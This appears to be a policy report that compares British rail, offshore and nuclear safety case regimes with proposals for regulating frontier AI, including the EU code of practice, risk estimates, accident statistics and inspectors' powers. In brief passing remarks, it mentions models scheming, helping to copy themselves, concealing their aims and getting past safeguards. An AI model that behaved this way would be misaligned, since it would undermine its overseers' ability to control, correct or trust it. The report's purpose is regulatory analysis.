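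Buhl and colleagues suggest that an AI safety case could argue from guidelines, from comparisons with other systems, or from direct estimates of risk. They credit in a footnote the rail principles that inspired this approach. They treat Clymer and colleagues' four arguments, which include inability and control, as different ways to estimate risk.

They left out the conditions attached to each principle, although rail relies heavily on those conditions. They also present the three principles as ways to argue that a whole AI system meets its safety objective, whereas rail proposers choose a principle for each hazard. A new model might be no better than its predecessor at helping someone make a biological weapon but much better at breaking into computers. Comparing it with its predecessor could show that the first risk is acceptable, but not the second.

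### What would count as a recognised code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, would mostly fail the rail test for a code. It tells developers to run state-of-the-art tests, set their own levels of acceptable risk and report what they find. A developer could do all this and still have no proven way to stop a model from scheming, because the chapter describes how to manage risks but leaves most of the controls up to them.

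Its rules on protecting model weights come closer. Developers should keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights to a stated standard, and check at least every six months who has access. A developer that departs from these measures has to achieve the same objective another way, much as a railway does when it departs from a code. Computer security experts have used such measures for years, and rail law lets a proposer borrow a code from another industry if the assessor agrees that it works in the new setting. An AI regulator could reasonably accept these rules as protection against ordinary theft of weights, but it should be slower to accept them as protection against a hostile government or a model that helps to copy itself.

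New codes of practice take time to develop. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from industries including aviation and rail, describes how engineers, regulators and other experts built up existing software standards gradually and by consensus. The paper favours developing standards for machine learning in the same way, with machine learning specialists involved. But it covers only systems that finish learning from labelled examples before anyone uses them, and certifying those is a much narrower problem than certifying a general-purpose model that can use tools.

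Rail regulators are still working out how existing law applies to AI on trains and tracks. After a 2025 review, ORR agreed to update its guidance on the common safety method to cover AI, and is due to publish the update by the end of 2026.

Until better AI codes exist, an AI regulator should not copy the rail rule that following a code makes a risk acceptable without further analysis. That rule is safe only when experience has shown that the code controls the hazard. If the code is immature, the rule could excuse a developer from looking for dangers that the code's writers missed.

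### Estimating the risk of a catastrophe

As an example of a risk threshold, Buhl and colleagues use a 1 in 10 million chance per year that a model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people. That is a hundred times stricter than ONR's upper level for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more. In their sketch of a safety case, the developer argues that the model meets the threshold by showing that it stays below certain levels of dangerous capability. But experts choose those levels, and the sketch doesn't show why staying below them would keep the chance to 1 in 10 million rather than, say, 1 in 10,000.

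Rail's numerical targets would not solve the problem. If a million copies of a model ran around the clock, they would accumulate almost nine billion operating hours a year, and a dangerous failure at the stricter rail rate would happen about nine times a year. A target for AI would therefore have to limit the total rate of dangerous failures across all copies.

Failures per hour are also a poor measure of deliberate misuse. The failure rate of a signalling relay does not depend on anyone's intent, but an attacker can search for a request that gets past a model's safeguards and then use it repeatedly, and every copy of the model shares the same weakness. This is closer to what rail engineers call a systematic fault, for which the regulation relies on quality processes instead of a failure rate.

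An estimate of misuse would also fail the condition that small changes in assumptions should not change the result much. A developer might multiply its guesses about how many people will attempt an attack, how much the model will help them, and how often nobody will stop them. If each guess is too low by a factor of five, the estimate is too low by a factor of 125.

The developer could estimate risk in words instead of numbers. Rail law allows this, and the Office of Rail and Road considers it adequate for reorganisations, where precise figures would mean little. The EU code likewise accepts scores such as "moderate" or "critical". It also requires developers to define risk levels in terms of a model's capabilities and to add a safety margin for uncertainty. Using words makes the uncertainty easier to admit, but someone still has to justify accepting a "moderate" risk of mass death.

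Some parts of the problem are easier to measure, such as how often a filter misses known attacks or how quickly staff respond to an alert. If a model fails at a necessary step even when skilled testers help it, the developer has good evidence that the model cannot cause harm by that route. Such results can sometimes rule out a scenario, but even together they do not give a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

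### When an earlier model is a fair comparison

Comparing a new model with an earlier one avoids the need to estimate the new model's total risk. If the earlier model was acceptably safe and the new one is no more dangerous, the new one is acceptable too. The European Commission built this reasoning into its AI code, which lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model on a particular risk.

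The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Commission published the code in July 2025, or it has since been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable.
- The developer knows enough about how it works, what it can do and what safeguards it has.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Second, it must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the developer must not know of any other difference likely to raise the risk materially. The developer must also allow a margin for errors in the tests and gaps in its knowledge.

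This is stricter than just pointing to an older model, and most new frontier models should fail it because they are more capable than their predecessors. It suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, or an update that fixes errors without adding abilities. Repeating every test for such a model would take experts' time away from riskier models.

The condition for older models is weaker than its rail counterpart. A model that was on sale before the code appeared can qualify without a full assessment, as long as nobody has good reason to doubt its safety, whereas a railway would need evidence that its reference system was safe. A year on the market without a catastrophe is little evidence of safety, since a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing one would have a 99% chance of causing none that year.

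Changes in use are also easy to miss. Suppose a new model scores the same as the old one on every test, but customers can now connect it to their email and let it work unsupervised for hours. In rail terms, its interfaces and operating conditions have changed, so the old model is no longer a fair reference. The EU's tests name differences in capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, but not in access to tools or the number of users, although the code elsewhere lists both as sources of risk. A developer that relied on the matching scores could miss the change, though a careful one would catch it when considering new ways the model could cause harm.

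A successful comparison also exempts the developer from some outside checks. It does not have to have independent evaluators test the model for that risk, or give outside researchers free access to monitor the model after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer may not have to publish summaries of its safety reports. Those evaluators, researchers and summaries are the most likely to reveal that a comparison was wrong. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

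### Arguments from marginal risk

A developer can also argue from marginal risk, saying that releasing its model is acceptable because it adds little danger when similar models are already available. If anyone can download a model that explains how to attack a certain kind of server, withholding another that does it equally well may prevent very little harm.

The European Commission's code applies this reasoning to security, exempting a developer from the rules on protecting a model if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible for theft, because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than the free one. The exemption needs care where a model is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

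Rail's reference principle requires the reference system to be acceptably safe, whereas an argument from marginal risk works even if the existing models are dangerous. A train operator could not defend faulty brakes by pointing out that other trains on the line had faulty brakes too. An AI developer could correctly estimate how much harm one release adds while the total harm remains far too high. The argument can also become circular if two companies each justify a release by pointing to the other's model.

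### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer compares each new model only with the one before it, and accepts any increase in risk that looks minor. The table shows the total risk after several releases, as a multiple of the starting risk.

| Increase at each release | After 5 releases | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
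| 20% | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |

If the first model had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster that killed 100 people, a 20% increase with each release would take the risk past HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 at the 17th release. The developer could make every comparison honestly and might still not notice any of the increases, since nobody can measure such risks to within 20%.

Rail law has several defences against this. A new system must be at least as safe as its reference system, so the law doesn't allow even a small increase in risk. The reference system must still qualify for approval under current standards. When judging whether a change is significant, the proposer must also count earlier changes that it treated as insignificant. That count restarts whenever the proposer applies the full method, so risk could still creep up over a series of fully assessed changes if each assessment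 slightly underestimated the new system's risk.

At least on a strict reading, the EU code also blocks the simplest kind of chain. A model released after the code can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was "similarly safe" doesn't qualify. The developer must therefore keep using reference models that were fully assessed or that predate the code. But developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and can relax them from one full assessment to the next.

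Arguments from marginal risk have no such fixed starting point. One company might publish the weights of a model slightly more capable than the best free one, and a competitor might then do the same, with each release adding little to what was already available. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every release with the same reference and limiting the total risk, but it would have to act before a developer published the weights.

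## Whether safety case regimes reduced accidents

The older regimes would be much more persuasive models for AI if they had clearly reduced accidents. Rail statistics can't show whether they did, partly because safety cases were introduced within weeks of privatisation. Offshore oil and gas is a better test because the regime began at a known date, HSE estimated its effect on risk, and unintended escapes of oil or gas (hydrocarbon releases) have been recorded since 1992. The records suggest that the North Sea became safer, but they are much weaker evidence that safety cases were the reason.

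### Disasters, deaths and leaks

The regime exists to prevent disasters, but these are too rare for a count to show whether it works. Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, reports a rough calculation by Robin Pitblado, a risk expert at the company DNV. Two North Sea accidents in the 1980s, the capsizing of the Norwegian rig Alexander Kielland in 1980 and Piper Alpha, each killed more than 100 people. At that rate, about six more such accidents would have followed over the next 25 years, and none did. Pitblado thought the numbers were far too small to rely on.

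The result also depends on when the count starts. Britain had one accident on this scale in the 28 years between its first offshore licences in 1964 and the 1992 regulations. If that rate had continued, there would still have been a 47% chance of no such accident in the next 21 years.

Any comparison of offshore deaths that starts in 1988 is misleading, because Piper Alpha, that year, was the worst offshore accident ever. Later years would almost certainly have looked better under any law. According to the trade publication Oil & Gas Advancement, eight people died in Britain's offshore industry in the ten years to 2014/15, 95% fewer than the 167 killed on Piper Alpha.

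Hazards, a campaigning magazine, pointed out that HSE's figures for 2009/10 excluded 17 deaths in "offshore related travel incidents". Including them would raise the ten-year total from eight to 25.

Most deaths and injuries in ordinary years come from everyday hazards. The one person who died in 2014/15 fell from a height. Hopkins notes that companies have often had very low injury rates just before a major accident, because preventing falls does little to prevent explosions.

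Hydrocarbon releases are a better measure because they are common enough to analyse and a leak that ignites can destroy a platform, as happened on Piper Alpha. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, counted 4,294 releases between 1992 and 2012. On HSE's severity scale, 192 were major, 2,003 significant and 2,099 minor.

### The regulator's estimate in 1995

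HSE first evaluated the regime in 1995, before the deadline for every installation to have an accepted safety case. It predicted a 70% fall in deaths, based on 13 safety cases that contained enough figures to compare the risk before and after companies' planned improvements. About 8% of the offshore workforce worked on the installations these safety cases covered.

One steel platform dating from 1978 had 155 people on board at a time, or about 310 including those on leave. The operator estimated each person's risk of death at 3.9 in 1,000 a year, or 1.2 expected deaths a year among the 310. The planned work would reduce the risk to 0.83 in 1,000, or about 0.26 expected deaths a year. Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4.0 a year to 1.19.

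Three old production platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. On the other ten installations, the fall works out at a little over half, which is still large. HSE had not checked whether the 13 installations were typical of the industry.

The risk estimates came from calculations and judgements by the companies' own staff and contractors, not from observed deaths. HSE argued that many of the errors would cancel out when comparing risk before and after. That is true if a model overestimates both risks equally, but not if it overestimates how much the new equipment reduces risk.

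The starting figure is also hard to believe. If the sample was typical, four expected deaths a year among 8% of the workforce would imply 50 a year across the industry, equivalent to another Piper Alpha every three or four years. Britain's actual record was far better. The sample may have contained unusually dangerous platforms, but the models probably overstated the risk as well.

The estimate also assumed that companies would finish the work they had planned, but Baily reported that by 1996 some were reconsidering their promises. Even if they did finish, safety cases would account for only part of any improvement. The three old platforms were already undergoing major modification, partly for commercial reasons, and HSE acknowledged that several influences had probably contributed.

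#### Management and cost

The evaluation also asked companies what had changed their safety management. Nine of the 21 companies interviewed said the regulations had directly influenced it, and ten of the other 12 named the Cullen report as the main influence. These answers may understate the regulations' influence, because the regulations put Cullen's main proposals into law and companies had started preparing for them early. But some companies were reorganising their management for business reasons anyway, and one manager called the regulations a "happy coincidence".

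Most managers thought the important changes were in attitudes and procedures, which they expected to reduce accidents only over the long term. In a separate survey, most workers felt more confident about safety. These opinions are useful evidence of how companies worked, but they can't show how many accidents the regime prevented.

By the end of 1995 the industry had spent or committed an estimated £1.2 to £1.4 billion to comply with the safety case regulations. This was about half of everything it spent in response to Piper Alpha and the Cullen report, and near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast.

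HSE's economists forecast that the regime would bring benefits worth £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, against costs of about £1.6 billion to £2.4 billion. They expected only £1.1 billion of the benefit to come from fewer catastrophes, which would not have covered the cost of the regime. The rest would come from better management preventing smaller accidents.

### Releases from 1995 to 2011

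Acheampong and colleagues carried out the most detailed statistical study of the regime's results. They modelled the number of releases per installation, allowing for each installation's type, age, location and water depth, and found that releases fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40% over the period. They read this as a sign that companies and the regulator were committed to reducing risk under the regime.

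The model measures only the passing of time, not the regime itself, so anything that improved steadily over those years, such as better-designed seals or gas detectors, would count in the regime's favour. The regulations were in force throughout, so the study has no earlier period for comparison, and it does not include another country. It also lacks data on companies' maintenance spending or where HSE sent its inspectors.

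When Acheampong and colleagues added the oil price to their model, the estimated fall shrank to 0.8% a year, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated effect of oil prices was also indistinguishable from zero, so this does not show that they caused the improvement. Prices rose during much of the period, which makes their effect hard to separate from that of time. A second model, better suited to such uneven data, gave a fall of 3.6% a year. Adding the oil price raised that estimate to 5.1%, but made it so uncertain that the true figure could still have been zero.

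The estimates for individual years are more revealing than the trend.

| Year | Releases compared with 1995, after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | Between 5% fewer and 8% more |
| 2005 | 10% fewer |
| 2006 | 26% fewer |
| 2007 | 30% fewer |
| 2008 | 42% fewer |
| 2009 | 40% fewer |
| 2010 | 41% fewer |
| 2011 | 371% more |

Acheampong and colleagues do not explain the 2011 figure, which conflicts with the decline they describe elsewhere and is probably a data error. Excluding 2011, releases hardly changed for nine years and then fell by about 40% over the next four.

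If writing safety cases had reduced releases, most of the benefit should have appeared in the 1990s, when companies wrote their first ones and made the improvements they had promised. Releases may have fallen in the years after Piper Alpha, but the study would not show this because it starts in 1995. Either way, writing safety cases does not explain a fall that began in 2005.

### What changed after 2004

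Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected ageing offshore equipment under Key Programme 3. Many installations had reached or passed the end of their intended life, and companies had cut staff and maintenance when oil was cheap in the 1990s. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, summarises the results from the 100 installations that HSE inspected. More than half had plant in poor condition. Ventilation systems that should keep smoke and gas away from sheltering crew failed to some degree in 64% of tests. Some operators relied on paper risk assessments to make up for deteriorated equipment.

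All of these installations needed an accepted safety case, so the results are strong evidence that acceptance did not keep equipment in good condition.

The timing suggests that the inspections may have reduced releases. An inspector who finds a corroded pipe can make the company replace it, whatever the company promised in its safety case. But HSE was already pushing for improvement before the programme began. It wanted to cut major and significant releases by 10% a year, from 113 in 2001/02 to 60 by 2007/08, according to its report *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008*.

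Higher oil prices may also have given companies more money for repairs, but the same HSE research suggests that high prices encouraged drilling in marginal fields while operators looked for new ways to cut costs. Revised safety case regulations took effect in the same period, but they mainly reduced how often companies had to resubmit their cases.

A better test would compare the 100 inspected installations with the rest to see whether releases fell first where inspectors had been. Until someone does this, the inspections are only a plausible explanation for the fall. If they did cause it, the safety case regime was partly responsible, because inspection is part of the regime. That would still be very little evidence for the value of an AI safety case that nobody checks against the system in use.

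### The latest figures

The improvement was interrupted in 2009/10, when major and significant releases rose from 61 to 85. Steve Walker, the head of HSE's offshore division, had recently praised the British system to the American commission on the Macondo blowout. He called the number of releases a key indicator of how well the industry was managing its potential for major accidents, and told companies to improve.

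The numbers have fallen considerably since then. The recent figures in the table come from HSE's *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025) and *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026), which HSE has not validated.

| Period | Major and significant releases |
|---|---|
| 2001/02 | 113 |
| 2008/09 | 61 |
| 2009/10 | 85 |
| 2023 | 21 |
| 2024 | 27 |
| 2025 | 19 |

This fall should not all be read as a gain in safety, because British oil and gas production has declined since its peak in 1999, and HSE changed how it records some releases in 2014 and 2015. But none of the releases in the last three years was major. OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), from the industry's trade body, counts 2024 as the fifth year in a row without a major release, so 2025 was the sixth. Between 1992 and 2012 there were almost ten major releases a year. Chance and changes in recording are unlikely to explain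 a difference that large.

HSE has been cautious about the run without major releases. Its meeting minutes, *OMAHAC 7 May 2025* (2025), record that releases rose in 2024, with a rapid increase at the end of the year. They also record that some significant gas releases "were downgraded" because of where they happened or how likely they were to escalate. The absence of major releases therefore depends partly on how officials classify them.

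People in the industry also disagree about the state of the equipment. OEUK reported that the maintenance backlog was shrinking, while the union complained at the meeting that companies were not dealing with it and that workers were afraid to raise concerns. According to the training company Astutis, nobody died in 2024, but HSE's inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed that year as poor or worse.

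Isolating equipment before maintenance remains a weakness offshore. Workers have to shut the equipment off from the rest of the plant so that oil or gas can't escape, and failure to do so is close to the hazard that destroyed Piper Alpha. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) names isolation failures as a main cause of releases and says that inspectors continue to find serious failings.

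### What other official reviews found

HSE has commissioned at least two further studies of whether such regimes work. In one, from 2003, the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the perceived benefits and drawbacks of safety cases. Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, sometimes because a company had never examined its operations so systematically before. Opinions differed on whether safety cases improved safety culture or justified their cost.

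A 2006 study compared major accidents before and after the 1999 onshore chemicals regime began. According to Hopkins, the study found "no direct evidence" that the regime was reducing the risk, and added that none would have been expected because the accidents were so rare. This is a fair defence of the regime, but it also means that no plausible accident record could have shown the regime to be a failure.

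After the Macondo blowout, the European Commission proposed safety case regimes for offshore oil across the European Union. It estimated that Britain's regime had halved the risk of a major accident, and inferred that countries without one could expect to halve their losses by adopting one. Hopkins traced this figure to a 50% fall in British injury and death rates, which are a poor guide to the risk of explosions. The estimate was so controversial that experts had to review it, and their chair concluded that none of the competing analyses was "wholly right or wrong".

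Hopkins, who wanted the United States to adopt safety cases, called the Commission's prediction "largely a guess". He considered the release figures better evidence. Major and significant releases had each fallen by at least half since 1992, so he thought it reasonable to conclude that the risk of a major accident had also fallen, though by an unknown amount. The British data don't support a much stronger conclusion, and they don't show what caused the decline.

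Hopkins then tried to justify the regime without measuring its benefits. One argument was that many deaths at once do more harm to society than the same number spread out. Some risk analysts use a rule of thumb that 100 deaths together are 10,000 times as bad as one. If one life is worth $10 million, an accident that killed 100 people would then cost $100 billion, and preventing it might pay for the whole regime. Hopkins did not recommend using the rule in real calculations. The rule also concerns only the value of preventing a disaster, so the argument still needs evidence that safety cases prevent disasters.

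### The argument over the North Sea and the Gulf of Mexico

Nancy Leveson, whose criticism of safety cases focuses on biased reasoning, also wrote that some industries that adopted them had "much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson replied in a review with the same title as her paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, that Leveson gave no source and that North Sea data did not support her claim.

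Wilkinson is right that the claim lacks support. It also doesn't specify what the rates were higher than. Offshore oil may well be more dangerous than some industries without safety cases, but it was dangerous before it had them. Wilkinson's own evidence is also weak, because the HSE figures he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they can't show what it changed. He also helped develop the regime as an HSE regulator, though he concedes that nobody has separated its effect from other influences.

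Leveson compared safety cases with the way the United States Navy keeps its nuclear submarines safe. Wilkinson objected that one organisation runs a small number of similar submarines, while dozens of companies run offshore installations that differ greatly from one another. Detailed rules are much easier to write for the submarines. Frontier AI is somewhere in between, because it has few leading developers but its systems change quickly.

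Leveson has a stronger argument about how safety cases can do harm. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Her example is the Nimrod. The findings of Key Programme 3 also fit this description, since operators had decaying equipment even though their safety cases had been accepted. But neither example shows that the equipment would have been in better condition without a safety case.

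#### Comparing Britain with America

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued after Macondo that the United States should not copy the British system. She cited Key Programme 3 and accident figures that drilling companies had reported to their trade association. The totals for 2007 to 2009 are as follows.

| | American waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 113 million | 106 million |
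| Deaths | 5 | 1 |
| Injuries causing time off work | 108 | 171 |
| All recorded deaths and injuries | 651 | 505 |

Steinzor concluded that the two regions' safety records were closer than admirers of the British system would expect. European waters had more injuries that kept people off work, but fewer injuries overall and fewer deaths. These figures barely support even her conclusion, because companies reported them voluntarily, nobody audited them, and the European figures are not limited to Britain. Steinzor also warned that routine injuries are an imperfect guide to the risk of a major accident. Her evidence from Key Programme 3 is much better.

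Hopkins used figures that offshore regulators had collected for the same years. Losses of well control, collisions, fires and deaths were all less likely in Norway than in the United States, although Norway reported about twice as many injuries. Hopkins concluded that Norway controlled major risks better. Macondo was a loss of well control, so the frequency of such losses is a more relevant measure than the injury figures Steinzor used.

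The data cover only three years and two countries. Norway has what Hopkins considered essentially a safety case regime, but Norwegian and American companies also differ in their history, culture and working conditions. To show whether a new law made a difference, a comparison would need data from both countries before and after one of them changed its law.

Steinzor also asked how BP could have worked under the British regime for years and still failed so badly in the Gulf of Mexico. If safety cases changed how companies think, BP should have applied what it learned in Britain to its work in the Gulf. In the 1995 evaluation, 15 of 16 oil companies said that the British regulations benefited their operations overseas. Either those benefits were smaller than the companies believed, or they did not last. A defender of the regime could reply that BP faced no regulator in the Gulf who would reject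 a weak argument. That may be correct, but a defender who says so can no longer claim that writing safety cases changes a company permanently.

### Reviews across industries

Five years after Sujan and colleagues pointed out the lack of empirical evidence for safety cases, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for research on whether safety cases are worth the effort and still found very little. The three, who all work on safety cases at the University of York, warned in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021) that the field risked a "crisis of legitimacy".

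The main study drew on published literature and interviews with people who used safety cases. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Stronger evidence is hard to get because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and nobody is likely to pay to build the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without.

Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety activities lack such evidence too, so its absence is no particular reason to think safety cases are ineffective. They also think that whether safety cases "work" is the wrong question. Writing one takes money and engineers' time that a company could spend on something else, such as more testing or following a detailed standard, so the useful comparison is with the best alternative use of the same effort.

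To judge whether safety cases work, researchers need to know how they are supposed to change what people do. Habli and colleagues suggest comparing competing explanations, including unfavourable ones. If a safety case helps because writing it forces engineers to think about their system, having software generate the document would remove most of the benefit, but automatic drafting might do little harm if the benefit comes from a critical reader finding mistakes. Observing engineers at work could help decide between these explanations without waiting for an accident.

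AI developers could run such studies more cheaply than oil companies. One team could write a safety case for a model while another used the same number of hours to attack the model's safeguards. Researchers could then compare how many real weaknesses each team found. The results would be better evidence than the offshore industry had when it spent more than £1 billion, though they would not show that either method prevents catastrophes.

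### Why nuclear accidents cannot settle the matter

Nuclear power has Britain's oldest regime, but its accident record is even less informative. Commercial nuclear power stations have always needed licences, so there is no period without licensing to compare against, and the Windscale fire alone is not enough to estimate an accident rate.

A long record without accidents is also weak evidence that the risk is very low. Suppose a country ran 15 reactors for 60 years without a serious accident. Those 900 reactor-years would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about 1 in 300 a year for each reactor. ONR's upper level for the deadliest accidents is 1 in 100,000 a year. Showing from experience alone that each reactor met it would take about 300,000 reactor-years, or 20,000 years of running the same 15.

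Including other countries would add reactors and a few serious accidents, but also different designs, operators and laws. As on the railways, engineers can instead use design and component data to support a claim that a reactor is safe. Those data can't show whether the law requiring a safety case made the reactor safer than another law would have.

### Measuring the effect of a regime for AI

To tell whether its regime worked without waiting for catastrophes, a frontier AI regulator would need to count other incidents, as HSE counts releases. These could include successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards, unauthorised access to model weights, and cases where a model acted outside the limits set by its developer.

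The regulator should start recording incidents before it requires safety cases. The offshore records begin in 1992, the year ministers made the regulations, which is one reason nobody can say how much difference the regulations made. The regulator could also introduce the requirement in stages, for example by starting with models that can run commands on other computers, and compare the results with those for models not yet covered. Delaying protection to allow a comparison would be hard to defend if the risk were severe, but regulators often introduce new requirements in stages anyway.

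Failures of AI safeguards would be harder to count than gas leaks offshore, where an engineer can estimate how much gas escaped. Whether a safeguard has failed depends on what the developer meant to block, and a developer that searches harder will report more failures. A new regime that leads developers to search harder might therefore appear to make things worse at first. The regulator could reduce this problem by having the same outside team run the same kinds of attack on every developer's models each year.

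Engineers also understand how a leak leads to an explosion, so they have good reason to think that fewer leaks mean less danger. Researchers know much less about which small failures of an AI system precede a large one. A model that was concealing its aims might produce no warning events, in which case a falling count would not mean less danger.

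## The powers behind the regimes and the powers over AI

Counting incidents helps only if someone has the power to act on the results. When HSE finds a corroded gas pipe, it can order the operator to repair the pipe or stop using it, and an operator that ignores the order commits a crime. No British official has similar authority over an AI model. The European Commission gained some such authority in August 2026, while American states have mostly required companies to publish and report information.

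### What a British inspector can order

Section 20 of the 1974 Act lets inspectors enter a workplace at any reasonable time, or at any time if they think it may be dangerous. On an offshore platform, an inspector could photograph a compressor, take a failed seal, copy the maintenance records and order the crew to leave the area untouched. The inspector can also make people answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against the person who gave them, so a technician has less reason to hide a mistake. The Energy Act 2013 gives nuclear inspectors similar powers.

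If a company is breaking the law, an inspector can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing the breach. For example, an operator that had stopped testing its gas detectors might get two months to start again. If an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury, the inspector can serve a prohibition notice, which stops the activity until the company has dealt with the danger. A prohibition notice doesn't require a breach of the law, and it can take effect at once. The company can appeal against either notice. An appeal automatically suspends an improvement notice, but an activity stopped by a prohibition notice normally has to stay stopped until the appeal is decided.

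Inspectors can serve these notices on an installation whose safety case HSE has already accepted. HSE can also refuse to accept a case. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, a document counts as the "current safety case" only if the regulator has accepted it. HSE refused none of the first 225 cases for existing installations, but the prospect of refusal led one rig owner to withdraw from British waters.

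Nuclear inspectors can go further, because Condition 31 of the site licence lets ONR direct a company to shut down any plant or process, which then needs ONR's consent to restart. In May 1998, after a digger cut the power supply to the fuel plants at Dounreay, in northern Scotland, inspectors directed the Atomic Energy Authority to stop work there.

ONR can also keep a reactor shut down by withholding permission to restart it. In March 2018 EDF shut down a reactor at Hunterston B, on the west coast of Scotland, for inspection and found about 370 cracks in its graphite core. The safety case EDF had written allowed 350. EDF could not raise that limit on its own authority, so it had to write a new argument, and ONR did not let the reactor restart until August 2020.

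A nuclear company cannot escape these powers by giving up its licence. According to ONR, the company normally remains responsible for the site until nothing there poses a radiation danger, and ONR can still issue directions after the licence has ended. ONR may also change or revoke any licence condition at any time.

Nuclear and offshore companies pay for their own supervision. ONR recovers its costs from licence applicants and holders, and HSE charges offshore duty holders for its work. AISI depends on public money, so a government that wanted more testing of AI models would have to pay for it.

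### Fines and prison

On 25 March 2012 gas began escaping from a well on Total's Elgin platform, about 150 miles east of Aberdeen. All 238 people on board got off safely, but the leak lasted 51 days and released more than 6,000 tonnes of gas and condensate. HSE investigated, Scottish prosecutors brought the case, and Total pleaded guilty. In December 2015 a court in Aberdeen fined the company £1.125 million even though nobody had been hurt, because exposing people to risk is an offence.

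A nuclear case from 2024 is closer to the concerns of AI companies. Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large nuclear site in north-west England, pleaded guilty to three cybersecurity offences committed between 2019 and 2023. It had failed to protect sensitive information adequately and had missed yearly security checks. ONR found no evidence that attackers had exploited the weaknesses. A London court still fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay about £53,000 in costs, because Sellafield had not followed the security plan it had written and ONR had approved.

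Neither fine was large for the company that paid it. Total lost far more from the interruption to production than it paid in court. For a big company, an order to stop work can therefore be a stronger threat than prosecution, although a conviction establishes publicly that the company broke the law.

Individuals can go to prison. In February 2004 a runaway trailer killed four railway workers at Tebay, in north-west England. Mark Connolly, whose small firm supplied the trailer, had disconnected its brakes. A court convicted him of manslaughter and safety offences and sentenced him to nine years, reduced to seven on appeal. The 1974 Act alone allows at most two years, so the longer sentence depended on the manslaughter convictions. Connolly had tampered with the brakes himself, but prosecutors find it much harder to prove that a senior manager of a large company caused a particular failure.

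### Britain has a testing institute but no regulator

AISI has none of these powers. *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AISI "is not a regulator" and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or learn about incidents, or that anyone will act if AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

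The committee identified ten gaps in British arrangements. Most have a close counterpart in the older regimes.

| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest counterpart in the older regimes |
|---|---|
| No statutory power to obtain access to models | Inspectors' right to enter and investigate |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Offshore verification of safety-critical equipment |
| Too little control over training, internal use and containment | Nuclear hold points and operating rules |
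| No safety evidence required before release | Acceptance of the offshore safety case |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Compulsory reports of hydrocarbon releases |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Prohibition notices and nuclear directions |

The other four gaps concern definitions of acceptable risk, irreversible releases, liability and whistleblowers. The committee also wants ministers to consider a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, similar to the general duty in the 1974 Act. A law requiring safety cases would fill only the fourth row of the table. Officials could then read a developer's argument but could not check it against the model or act on what they found.

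#### The cyber bill

The government has not introduced a bill specifically to regulate frontier AI. Instead, it has been adding powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals and energy supplies.

In August 2026 ministers proposed a power to block risky technology suppliers. According to *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026), a senior minister could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying a supplier's products, or to disable or remove equipment already installed. Ministers would have to announce that they had given an order, but would not have to name the supplier or send it a copy of the order.

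If ministers used this power against an AI developer, the order would go to the developer's customer, unlike a prohibition notice. A minister could make a hospital stop using a model while the developer kept training it and selling it to others. That could protect the hospital, but a developer that never saw the order would have no clear account of what to fix.

In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Days later, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords wanted an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems.

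The government's own announcement in October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), was more cautious. Ministers promised to consider how companies should identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and to prepare for incidents involving autonomous agents. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he could only ask them to comply, whereas an HSE inspector who reached the same view of a compressor could issue a prohibition notice.

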